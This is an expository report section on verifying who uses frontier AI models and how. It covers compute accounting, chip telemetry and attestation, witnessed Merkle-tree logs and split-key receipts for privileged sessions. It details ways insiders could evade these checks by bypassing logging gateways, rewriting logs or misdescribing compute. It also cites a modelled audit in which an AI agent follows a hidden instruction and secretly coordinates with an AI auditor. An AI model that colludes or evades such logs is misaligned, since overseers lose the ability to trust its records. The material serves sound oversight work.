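Compute accounting can also fail when the residual is zero. Suppose an executive has agents on 2,000 accelerators study how to disable a country's military communications, and a loyal manager records the work as security research. The cloud invoice, the electricity meter and the company's declaration all match, because the company reported the computing hours accurately and lied only about their purpose.

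Besides looking for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues would separately check that a company ran the models and used the data it declared, and that these complied with the rules. The auditor might re-run part of a job to check that it gives the recorded output, but that wouldn't show why somebody wanted that output. To find that out, the auditor would have to compare requests with users' duties, as Forethought recommends.

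Honest companies also have to judge what their computing power was used for. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Where work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That choice is cautious, but another company could reasonably classify the same work differently, and an electricity supplier couldn't confirm which classification was right.

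A company can also understate how much work its machines did. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server could do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another could do 200 of A or 100 of B. The company claims to have done 100 operations on each server when it did 200 on each. The physical measurements are consistent with both the claimed and the actual work, so half the work goes undetected. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting any explanation in which the company assigns jobs to machines so inefficiently.

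### How much scale an insider needs

Even so, compute accounting limits how much an insider can do in secret, and some ways of seizing power would take a lot of computing. Someone who wanted AI agents to replace thousands of uncooperative officials, watch a whole population or attack many computer networks at once would have to run them for weeks. Secretly training a new model would also take many machines. An insider would need very little computing, though, to get strategic advice, find one serious software flaw or copy the weights. Compute accounting is therefore most useful against the later stages of a plot, when somebody is using AI in place of a large staff.

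The company-wide total is too coarse for this purpose, since 1% of it might be enough to run tens of thousands of agents. An auditor could do the subtraction separately for each cluster, starting with those that run the most capable unreleased models. In a cluster of 2,000 accelerators, a 1% error is 20 accelerators, or about 140 sessions on the middle estimate above. Baker and colleagues expect finer measurements to be more accurate, but such measurements also need more equipment. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas measuring each chip precisely from outside might require changing the design of thousands of servers.

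Repeating the test also helps. A 1% gap on one day could easily be measurement error. But if the same cluster shows a gap every night between midnight and 4 a.m., and none during the day, the auditor has a pattern that someone at the company should be able to explain.

The auditor can treat an unexplained residual like an exception in a bank confirmation. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating the cluster or team more closely. They compare this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors sometimes respond to an ambiguous finding by having a facility's whole inventory recounted, which is slow and expensive. States that had signed a treaty could demand that the machines stop during the investigation. A private auditor cannot demand this, but can report the unexplained hours.

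The auditee's compute invoices and electricity records don't help once somebody has taken the weights elsewhere. The stolen model's use appears on another customer's invoice and another building's electricity bill, so the auditee's own totals still match.

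## Chip telemetry and hardware attestation

An electricity meter measures a whole building or cluster, but the AI chips inside also record their own activity. These records, called telemetry, can show whether a particular chip was busy at a given minute. Some chips can also sign a statement about the software they are running, which is called attestation. Although an outside manufacturer designed the chips, whether an auditor can treat telemetry and attestation as evidence from outside the company depends mostly on who controls the machines around the chips.

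### From the chip to the auditor

Data-centre operators watch their chips closely because a chip that overheats or waits for data wastes money. Nvidia offers them a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects measurements like these:

| Measurement | Why the operator wants it | What it could tell an access auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | To find idle or slow chips | Whether the chip was working at a given time |
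| Power and temperature | To stay within the power budget and find hot spots | Whether a supposedly idle chip was working |
| Memory bandwidth | To find bottlenecks | A hint about the kind of work, since running a finished model often strains memory more than arithmetic |
| Traffic between chips | To find failing links | Whether the chip was working with others, as large models require |
| Driver and firmware versions | To keep machines uniform | Whether somebody changed the low-level software |
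| Location | To keep an inventory | Roughly where the chip is |

None of these measurements identifies a user or contains a question.

Suppose a chip helps answer a question at 22:41. Its counters record that it is 80% busy, and its sensors record that it draws 900 watts. The driver, the program the server uses to control the chip, reads these values. A management program then gathers the readings from all the server's chips. The company can keep the readings on the server or install a reporting program that sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The auditor may see them on the service's website or in a report that the company downloads.

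All three programs run on a server whose administrators work for the auditee or its cloud provider. Administrators decide which servers report, and someone with full control of a server can change its reporting software. Nvidia publishes the reporting program's source code so that customers can check what it collects, but an auditor who reads that code doesn't know whether a particular server runs the published version.

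Unsigned telemetry is the auditee's own record, even when it appears on Nvidia's website. Nvidia could confirm to an auditor which figures it received, but not whether they were accurate.

Nvidia's copy still has some value. If readings reach Nvidia within minutes, an administrator can't hide March activity in June by editing only the company's database. The administrator would have to falsify the readings as they were sent, and the false readings would have to match the electricity meter's. An executive with loyal administrators might manage that, but an employee who only uses the chips probably couldn't.

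### How a chip signs a report

Attestation replaces some of the trust in administrators with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Systems differ in their details, but the process has five main steps:

1. During production, the manufacturer places a secret key in the chip, where nobody is supposed to be able to extract it. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
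2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads. The measurement is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
3. The auditor sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip returns a report that contains the measurement and the random number, and signs it with the secret key. The software can add information of its own, such as the fingerprint of a model.
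5. The auditor makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026) describes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match a reference value that the auditor trusts, and the random number must be the one the auditor just sent.

The last check stops the company from replaying an old report that it saved while the machine was running approved software.

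To attest a complete program, a company normally runs it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the hardware encrypts. The hardware also includes the program in the measurement.

If a company publishes a reference fingerprint but not the program behind it, a match shows only that the same unknown program is still running. To establish what that program does, the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, has to read the source code, build the program from it and calculate the fingerprint independently.

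If everything matches, the auditor knows that a genuine chip started exactly this code. The report does not show who queried the program, why, or whether anyone had approved the query. It also does not cover other chips. A company with 10,000 chips could produce perfect reports for 9,900 of them while an executive used the other 100.

A valid report also doesn't show that the program behaves well. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) discusses credentials that companies issue to running software after attestation. Such a credential proves that a trusted process is running but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. The measurement covers the code at the start, and a program that takes instructions afterwards can do many different things without changing its fingerprint.

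### An attested logging program

An auditor could use hardware attestation by having the attested program keep the access log. Suppose the company encrypts the weights of build 12, and a key service gives the decryption key only to a machine whose signed report matches the approved program. That program writes a log entry before it returns any answer. An administrator who wanted to exempt a user from logging would have to change the program. That would change its fingerprint, so the key service would not give the machine the decryption key.

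Bicakci proposes a similar record for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their writing to the model, but an applicant who appeals may want proof that the agency followed the rules. For each application, the sealed program signs a record that contains the time, the output, and fingerprints of the original application, the cleaned-up text given to the model, and the model with its rules. An auditor can check the record without seeing the model.

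The same method would work for several fields of an access log:

| Field | What a signed entry would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| User | The program received employee 4471's credential | Who was using the credential |
| Model version | The weights had build 12's fingerprint | Whether build 12 also ran elsewhere |
| Safeguards | The program ran with its safeguards off | Whether there was a good reason |
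| Time | The order in which the program handled requests | The clock time, unless it comes from a source that the company can't set |
| Request and response | The stored text is what the program received and returned | What the person meant to do with the answer |
| Approval | The program found request 883 marked as approved | Whether the team leader really agreed |

Nobody outside an AI company would notice if the record of an employee's query were missing, whereas a grant applicant would notice if the agency had no record of her evaluation. Numbering the log's entries would reveal a deletion from the middle. But an administrator could still delete the most recent entries or restore an older copy without being detected, unless an outside party holds cryptographic hashes of the log.

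Whoever runs the key service could release the key to a program that keeps no log, so an outsider would have to share control of the service. Because the company trained the model, it may also have kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from before it sealed them. Attested logging would largely rule out unlogged use on the sealed machines, but the auditor would still have to find out whether any other machine holds a usable copy. That is hard, though inventories and compute accounting can help.

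### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system for a related problem. An AI developer doesn't want to show an auditor its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to show the developer the test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. The system runs the tests inside a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into.

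The developer can first compress its model inside the sealed area, which signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted tests, to the sealed area, which runs the tests and publishes a signed result in a public log. Finally, customers can use the model in another sealed area, which won't start if the model's fingerprint differs from the audited model's.

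Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals. The attestation must identify the exact model and the exact version of the tests. The weights and the test data must stay secret. Anyone must be able to look up the fingerprints of the software, the model and the tests. Each session must start with empty memory, so nothing passes from one user to the next. Users must be able to verify that an answer came from the audited model.

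The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in sealed areas on Amazon's cloud. The sealed areas could not use AI accelerators, so the team used ordinary processors and compressed the model to four bits per parameter. They sent it 500 prompts for each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarising, and toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an Nvidia accelerator without a sealed area.

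| | Compressed model, sealed area | Uncompressed model, accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Sealing the model doesn't seem to have worsened its answers, since the compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the knowledge questions on ordinary processors without a sealed area. But the system was about 110 times slower than the accelerator. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as the accelerator, but their prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure seems to be for ordinary processors without a sealed area, and adding one roughly doubles the cost. They expect accelerators that support sealed areas to reduce the overhead to perhaps five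 times.

At the time, such accelerators could not split a sealed model across several chips, as the largest models require. Companies have since begun to offer or design similar services. By April 2026, Microsoft was running a language model in a sealed virtual machine on its cloud and had published which versions it had approved, according to Bicakci. Anthropic had also described its own technical approach by then.

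Attestable Audits would need a significant change to support an access audit, because its sealed program would also have to keep a log that the auditor could open. The current design hides a user's questions from the company that runs the model and gives the proof of each exchange to the user. This protects a hospital with confidential questions, but it would give the same privacy to an executive who used the system to plan a coup.

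Users also have to trust the maker of the sealed hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon. An auditor of Anthropic who used the same hardware would be relying on one of Anthropic's investors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the process on several makers' hardware, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. This would make the results harder to fake, but a flaw in any one maker's product could expose the weights.

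### Who has the machines

The main weakness of attestation in an access audit is that the auditee physically possesses the machines, and researchers have shown that someone in that position can defeat current protections. Intel and AMD, which make processors with sealed areas, have generally replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents machines in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears remote hackers or a curious administrator, but it is much less reassuring when the party under audit owns the building.

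Attestation is more convincing when the AI company rents its machines, because the cloud provider holds the hardware and the company's leaders would need its help to tamper with it. A provider that has invested in the company may be less likely to refuse, however. Attestation can also be useful in a company's own data centre if the suspect is a lone employee who cannot reach the servers unnoticed.

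Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chips could eventually verify AI use with a smaller margin of error than any other method they consider. For example, chips could keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. But they expect that people will probably be able to circumvent these features until much more research is done. They call for tamper-proof enclosures around servers and tamper protection in the chips themselves. They also want designs for a chip's security features to be openly published and heavily reviewed, and a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design. If existing chips turn out to be insecure, their owners may have to replace them, which would be very expensive for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

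Tamper-evident enclosures seem the most practical of these ideas for a private auditor. They would not have to withstand every attack, as long as attacks left marks the auditor could find on an unannounced visit.

### What Nvidia's service sends, and who has to use it

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips. Its reporting program sends data to Nvidia's cloud service about the server, its chips, the links between them, and the network. The program can't change a machine's settings, and Nvidia says it collects only machine telemetry and state data.

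The service also includes a form of attestation, in which the chip signs measurements of its configuration and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the values expected for that firmware. The customer sees a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, get telemetry without attestation.

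A pass in hardware attestation means that the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration. It doesn't identify the model that ran on the chip. Nvidia describes signatures on the integrity measurements used for attestation, but not on utilisation or power readings. An auditor shouldn't treat an unsigned utilisation figure as proven just because the same report includes a pass.

The service can also estimate where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the general method, as explained by Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with signed proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid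 reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves little. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's version of this check is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That may be enough to identify a country, but an access auditor would often want to know which of two buildings in the same city a chip is in.

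Nvidia's GPU fleet monitoring service was optional when the company previewed it in December 2025. Nvidia said the service contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*. A smuggler could decline to install it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

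Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol before they could become official Nvidia partners. At that point Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that these customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by US export officials. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites. It hasn't disclosed any penalties for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes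 with new strict guidelines attached*.

The new requirement does little for an access audit of a large American AI company, which is neither foreign nor a neocloud. The service covers just over 100,000 chips, about as many as Epoch AI counted in a single expansion of the Abilene site. The requirement is also meant to locate chips, which, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, doesn't establish who is using them.

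### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of tracking. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version did not require chip makers to add location tracking or remote shut-off, accepted some existing security practices as sufficient, and let the government waive parts of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

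By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the final text, according to people familiar with the talks (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

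According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That objection is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires some of its own customers to use software that can track chips.

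The act would not cover chips that an American company uses at home, and its reports would go to the government rather than to auditors. It might still help auditors indirectly. If manufacturers have to build a reliable way to identify and locate exported chips, they may well put it in every chip rather than make a separate version for the domestic market.

### Chip makers as confirming parties

A chip maker could confirm from its own records which chips it made, which keys it put in them and which firmware it released. An auditor could ask Nvidia to identify every chip it had supplied for the auditee's use, then have each one sign a fresh random number. If Nvidia lists 20,000 chips and 19,700 reply, the auditor can ask to see the other 300.

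This test could reveal machines that the company left off its list. Signatures would make it harder to fool than a visual count, because a replica server could not sign with the key of a genuine chip. US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers used replicas to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

But Nvidia often sells to server makers or cloud companies, so it may not know who ends up with a particular chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November that the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials were investigating over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* says that Bloomberg found evidence later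 that month of restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre. An auditor should therefore ask for the sales and shipping records behind any count.

The chipmaker's independence is a bigger problem. Nvidia's customers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA AI infrastructure buildout accelerates*. In 2025, Nvidia also announced plans to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. It is working with the cloud company CoreWeave on more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. For some chips, the maker is even less independent. Google designs its own AI chips, so the maker's confirmation would come from the company being audited. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, which is one of its investors.

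Nvidia's conflict of interest matters less for its signatures than for its letters to auditors. Its certificates and reference values serve many customers, so if it falsified them to protect one, another might notice. A private letter about one customer's telemetry has no such safeguard. The auditor should also get read-only access to the monitoring service directly from Nvidia, as a financial auditor can get read-only access to a client's accounts from a bank.

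With the auditee's permission, Nvidia could probably answer questions about particular chips. It could not answer the question about employee 4471 and build 12, because its service doesn't collect users' names or what they ask. An AI company would have good reason to refuse to give Nvidia that data, because Nvidia also sells chips to its competitors.

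## Tamper-evident logs with outside witnesses

Even if an attested program writes the log, an outside party has to be able to tell whether administrators later deleted or replaced entries. To do this, that party only has to store a 32-byte number that depends on every entry, without reading the log or keeping a copy of it.

### Hashes, chains and trees

The fingerprints that chips use in attestation are hashes, short numbers that a hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who holds the hash of a log entry can check later whether the entry has changed.

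Engineers often link a log's entries into a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If an administrator edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. But no entry follows the last one, so an edit there goes unnoticed. An administrator who controls the whole log can also edit entry 5 and recalculate every later hash, which produces a valid chain. To expose this kind of edit, somebody outside must have kept a hash from the original chain.

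Chains are also slow to check. If the auditor holds only the latest hash, the company has to hand over everything from entry 5 onwards to show that entry 5 belongs to the chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which is the root. This is the tree for a log with eight entries, where H stands for the hash function:

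| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Fours | h1–4 = H(h12, h34), h5–8 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | R8 = H(h1–4, h5–8) |

Suppose an outside witness has stored R8, and the auditor wants to know whether entry 5 was in the log at that time. The company gives the auditor entry 5 and the hashes h6, h78 and h1–4. The auditor hashes the entry to get h5, combines that with h6 to get h56, combines the result with h78 to get h5–8, and combines that with h1–4 to get a root. If this root equals R8, entry 5 was in the log when the witness stored R8. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require showing the auditor the other seven entries.

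Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion entries:

log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 hashes, and 30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries. When the example log grows to twelve entries, its root becomes R12 = H(R8, h9–12). The company sends the witness R12 and h9–12, and the witness combines h9–12 with the R8 it already holds. If the result is R12, the first eight entries have not changed. The proof needs more hashes when the old log's length is not a power of two, but *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a limit that works out to 31 hashes for a billion entries.

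### Deleting entry 5, and never writing it

If an administrator deletes entry 5 after the witness has stored R8, the seven remaining entries give a different root, so the company can't present them as the log the witness saw. If the company then adds new entries to the shortened log, the witness will reject the next root because no consistency proof connects it to R8. The company could keep h5 and destroy only the entry itself, but the auditor would then find a hash without a record and ask what the record contained.

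Suppose instead that someone sends the fifth request straight to the model server, bypassing the gateway that writes the log. The sixth request becomes entry 5, and the log ends up with seven entries. The witness stores their root. Every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds, and an auditor who reads all seven entries finds nothing wrong.

### What the witness checks

An AI company would not publish its access log, but it could publish the roots. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft that is not yet a standard, proposes rules for this. Under these rules, the company keeps its entries private and regularly sends outside witnesses a signed message called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint contains the log's current length and a hash-based summary much like a root, along with the length and summary from the previous checkpoint.

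The witness compares the previous values with the last checkpoint it accepted and checks the consistency proof. If either check fails, it must refuse to sign and treat the failure as evidence of tampering rather than a glitch. The company must declare the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so that a missing one is easy to notice. It must also name its witnesses, and a witness it runs itself doesn't count.

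Until a checkpoint reaches the witness, an administrator can still change the entries it will cover. If the company sends a checkpoint every ten minutes and the witness takes a minute to process it, the administrator has up to eleven minutes to rewrite an entry. If the company sends one only once a day, the administrator could have a full day.

A company could also show the witness one version of its log and the auditor another. The auditor can catch this by getting the root directly from the witness, as a financial auditor gets a balance directly from the bank. If the company sends different versions to different witnesses, the auditor has to ask several of them. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses' signatures, lets users require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust a proof. If the company has signed two conflicting roots for the same log, those signatures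 prove that it cheated.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log for AI agents and measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The full system posts roots to a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite, instead of sending them to a witness. A fork in their test is a second version of the log that splits off from the first.

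| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and outside copy of the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last event, as expected. The middle column assumes that the attacker leaves the stored tree hashes alone, but an administrator with full control of the system would change them too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim to detect missing events, and they explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals because the recorder can't capture actions that bypass it.

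A witnessed log protects mainly the last two of the seven points at which an administrator could falsify the record of a request. It reveals when someone edits or deletes stored entries, or leaves entries out of the file for the auditor. If the gateway hashes each request on arrival, the log also exposes a filter that drops records on the way to the database. It does not detect a borrowed account, an invented approval or a second route to the model.

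Witnessed roots could also help in Illinois, where a developer may stop its auditor from copying the log. The auditor could still get the root from the witness next year and use it to check whether anyone has changed the old entries.

A witness is nevertheless a poor confirming party. A bank keeps its own record of deposits, but the witness has only a number that the auditee calculated. Mih says that witnessing does not show that an entry is true, that the log is the company's only one, or that every record went into it. Mih lists confirmation from a counterparty among the separate evidence that would be needed to show that an entry is true.

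### Four grades of evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence about AI agents by who could falsify it without detection. Evidence at each grade withstands everything that evidence at lower grades withstands.

| Grade | Evidence | Whom it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own report | Nobody |
| 1 | A log that the provider controls | The agent, which can't edit the log |
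| 2 | A signed log whose roots outside witnesses hold | An operator or provider who changes entries after committing to them |
| 3 | Records that an attested program produces | A provider who invents entries before committing to them |

No grade protects against someone who has broken the attestation hardware. An ordinary access log is grade 1 at best. If the suspect is an executive who can give orders to the administrators, the auditor needs at least grade 2 to rely on old entries and at least grade 3 to rely on new ones.

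Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade, from 0 to 3, how independent the auditor is of the auditee and how few components an AI system used in the audit shares with the system it examines. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades because, they argue, someone who wants an undeserved good opinion needs to defeat only the weakest safeguard.

The paper applies this to an imaginary AI agent that checks a company's invoices against its orders and deliveries. Four things can go wrong. A supplier can hide an instruction in a note that makes the agent ignore a discrepancy. Someone can submit the same invoice twice with a different payee. An operator can rewrite the log afterwards. And the agent can secretly coordinate with an AI auditor. The table gives the modelled chance that an audit finds and reports each fault after the agent has missed it.

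| Audit | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same family of AI model, provider's logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different AI model and fixed rules, attested records | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed auditor, otherwise the same as the outside firm | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
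| Regulator-appointed auditor, different AI model and fixed rules, provider's logs | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

None of these percentages is a measurement. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs, and the results follow by multiplication:

chance of detection = chance of reporting a fault once found × chance of finding it × (1 if the records are good enough to show it, otherwise 0)

The estimates use a 0.6 chance of reporting for an internal team, 0.9 for a firm that the auditee pays and 1 for a regulator's appointee. The internal team's 5.9% chance of finding and reporting the fault is 0.6 times its 9.9% chance of finding it, and ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible inputs. The zeros don't depend on these inputs, because they come from the assumption that an auditor can't detect a rewritten log or secret coordination without tamper-evident records.

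That assumption is reasonable for a rewritten log, and it makes the last row of the table the most relevant to access audits. Even if a government appointed and paid the auditor and guaranteed its access, an auditor with only a log that the company could change without a trace would miss rewritten entries. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident.

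Attested records don't improve detection of the four faults in the model, since witnessed logs are enough to expose a rewrite. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add a fifth fault, in which the provider invents records before committing to them, no audit without attested records can catch it. An insider who invents ordinary-looking requests to account for the machine time of a secret project would be committing this fault. The model doesn't include requests that bypass the log altogether, for which the last factor in the formula would be 0 at every grade.

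### Integrity and coverage

Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish a record's integrity (whether anyone could have altered it) from its coverage (what it records). Their example comes from a company that hashes web pages to detect changes. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 of the 3,413 addresses it tracked returned exactly that amount. The hashes of those readings were correct, and anyone could have signed, witnessed and attested them, but they probably covered only the beginning of each page.

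Hashes are still worth having because they catch changes that simpler checks miss. In the same company's data, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash had changed were the same length as before, so checking length alone would have missed almost every change. Similarly, an auditor who only counts log entries would not notice if someone replaced one with another.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to come with a statement of its scope, covering whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. If a record lacks this statement, an auditor may not use it to draw conclusions about anything beyond the observation itself. For an access log, the company might declare that the log covers every request through the gateways of twelve named clusters in March, except automated health checks.

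The company writes this statement itself, so it could be false. But it gives the auditor a specific claim to compare with outside records, such as a cloud provider's list of thirteen clusters. The company would also find it harder to say later that the thirteenth was never meant to be in the log.

### Why web certificates end up in the log

On the web, a similar logging system has largely solved the problem of missing entries. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate in the bank's name to an impostor. The bank has no part in this and would not normally hear of it.

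Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and at least two organisations must run those logs. Chrome rejects public certificates that lack the required timestamps.

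Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so a fraudulent certificate for a bank has to be in the log to work, and the bank can find it there. The scheme relies on two outsiders with their own reasons to act. The browser maker wants to protect its users, and the bank wants to find certificates that it never requested.

The scheme has limits. Laurie and colleagues note that the logs don't detect bad certificates by themselves, so someone has to watch them. An impostor may also be able to use a certificate for up to twice the log's maximum delay before the certificate becomes visible. The logging rule applies only to certificates that the public's browsers have to trust. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a notice for US federal agencies, explains that nothing changes for an agency that uses its own internal authority for its internal sites. Those certificates don't have to be logged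 because no outsider has to trust them.

An employee's query to an unreleased model is like one of those internal certificates, because only the model server has to accept it, and the company controls that server. Creating a counterparty would mean giving an outsider control of something the model needs to run.

### A receipt before each session

The designs in the rest of this section are extrapolations from Certificate Transparency and attested logging, not systems that AI companies run. In the simplest design, a model server does not start a privileged session, such as one with the safeguards off, until an outside party has signed a receipt for it. The outside party keeps its own list of receipts, which the auditor can compare with the company's log.

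*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype with part of this mechanism. The prototype checks each request to an AI system against a policy, stores a record of the decision, and only then releases the decision with a signed receipt. The order matters because a system that answers first and saves the record later can lose the record in a crash, which an insider could cause on purpose.

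However, Beshane's receipts come from the operator's own system. A user who keeps one can demand the matching record from the operator, which protects a customer in a dispute. But in an access audit, the person holding the receipt may be the one misusing the model. Beshane acknowledges that without an outside witness the operator could still omit requests or keep two versions of the log, and that the prototype doesn't protect against someone who bypasses it.

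An outside issuer would solve the first problem but not the second, because an administrator could remove the receipt check from the server's software and the model would still run. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway inside attested hardware, which would reveal such a change, but the company must also be unable to run the model without the gateway.

### Splitting the key to the weights

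One way to do this is to give an outsider one of two shares of the key that the attested logging program needs to decrypt the weights. Suppose the key is 1011, although a real one would have 256 digits. A sealed program picks a random number, 0110, as the outsider's share, and gives the company 1101. Comparing the two shares digit by digit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, recovers 1011. Either share alone is consistent with every possible key, so neither party learns anything about the key from its own share.

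A privileged session on build 12 could then work as follows:

1. The logging program starts, and the outside key holder checks the chip's signed report.
2. The key holder sends its share in a form that only this program can read, and records the time, the machine and the model version. The program can now decrypt the weights.
3. Employee 4471 asks for a session with the safeguards off. The program sends the key holder a hash of the employee's number, the model version, the approval and the time.
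4. The key holder adds the hash to its own log and returns a signed receipt. Without a valid receipt, the program does not open the session.
5. The program logs the requests and, when the session ends, sends the key holder the root of those entries.

The key holder would resemble a bank much more closely than a witness does. It would have its own record of each session, because no session could start without it. If it issued 1,204 receipts in March and the company's log shows 1,203 privileged sessions, the auditor would know that one session is missing and when it started. Once the company disclosed the details behind the hash, the key holder could also confirm that employee 4471's credential opened a session on build 12 at 22:41. It could not confirm who was using the credential or whether the stated purpose was true.

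Someone also has to notice when an entry is wrong, as the bank does on the web. The key holder could notify employees whenever a session opens under their name, as card companies do for payments. A researcher on holiday would then learn that someone had used her account without waiting for an auditor to ask.

The choice of key holder matters as much as the choice of a confirming bank. A cloud provider that has invested in the AI company would be a poor choice. A government agency would be more independent of the company, but the people an access audit is meant to guard against might control the agency. A key holder with only one share can block use of the model but can't use it, which limits the damage a corrupt key holder could do.

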